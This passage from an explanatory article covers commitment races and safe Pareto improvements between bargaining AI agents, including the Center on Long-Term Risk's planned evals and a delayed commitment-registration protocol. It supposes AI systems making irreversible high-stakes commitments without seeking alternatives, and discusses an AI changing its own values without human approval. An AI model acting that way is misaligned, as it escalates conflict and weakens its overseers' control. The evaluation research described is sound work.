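When only the first driver dares, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of its 8. When both dare, a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither driver's strategic position has changed. In randomly generated games, payments of this kind made improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. The drivers can still race to be the one known for always announcing "dare".

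### Commitments that shut out improvements

An early commitment can make an improvement impossible. If A binds itself to destroy the computer unless B accepts 33.3 hours, with no exception for renegotiation, A can't accept the floor even after both sides see that it would make them better off.

Developers who aren't thinking about bargaining could still prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

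Its April 2026 agenda includes planned tests of whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. The tests would also look for models that misunderstand the concept, reject an improvement because they misjudge the other side's incentives, or make a high-stakes commitment without looking for alternatives. The group wants to start with conversations, then test negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

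A reader asked why powerful systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. The agenda says they probably will, but that less capable systems, or people, might make irreversible commitments first. It also warns that training models to avoid such commitments could have side effects, such as delaying commitments that would have made an improvement possible.

There is little evidence so far about how current models behave. The agenda reports that they were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) has since set out a workflow for the tests and proposes what should count as a clear failure. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has posted a brief report on its first evaluations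 and is building a benchmark, but has too few people to move quickly. The update gives no failure rates.

### Leaving the choice of standard for later

Other designs commit an agent to a way of choosing a standard later. For example, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Clifton suggests that agents agree on a model of the world when they meet and only then apply a bargaining solution. Such agents don't have to rush their thinking about the facts, and a module for weighing new arguments lets them correct an honest oversight.

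But A and B already agree on the facts, and A gains by committing to a list of acceptable solutions that contains only Kalai–Smorodinsky. Clifton's design therefore reduces the harm from ignorance, but the race shifts to which solutions each party lists as acceptable.

DiGiovanni would rather leave most decisions about bargaining strategy to later and wiser systems, and have people focus on putting safe Pareto improvements in place in time. Waiting removes the race only if the other side waits too. If B commits to Nash while A is still thinking, a wiser A that best-responds gets 50 hours, when it might have got 66.7 by committing first. Even if both wait, their successors may still disagree, and having safe Pareto improvements already in place limits how much they can lose if they do.

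Another proposal is a shared system for registering commitments, where each commitment takes effect only after a fixed delay. During the delay, each party can withdraw its commitment, and it submits its final decision sealed, so nobody else can read it. A party may make its decision depend on the other's only if the other's commitment takes effect earlier.

Suppose A registers a commitment to Kalai–Smorodinsky one second before B registers one to Nash. Without the delay, the commitments would clash and B would get nothing. The delay lets B submit the decision "if A keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine" and get 33.3 hours. A can't make its own decision depend on B's, so it has little reason to back down. B could still insist on Nash, but that is less likely because both sides know A registered first.

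The protocol makes a clash much less likely but still rewards whoever registers first. Its designer accepts this and aims to confine the race to a single moment at the start. A further rule lets the parties negotiate an improvement on the hasty result before it becomes final. But it must also be hard for the parties to commit outside the protocol, since a B that had bound itself to Nash elsewhere could not withdraw. The designer considers this the hardest part, and suggests that agents adopt the protocol before any of them knows it has an advantage in committing.
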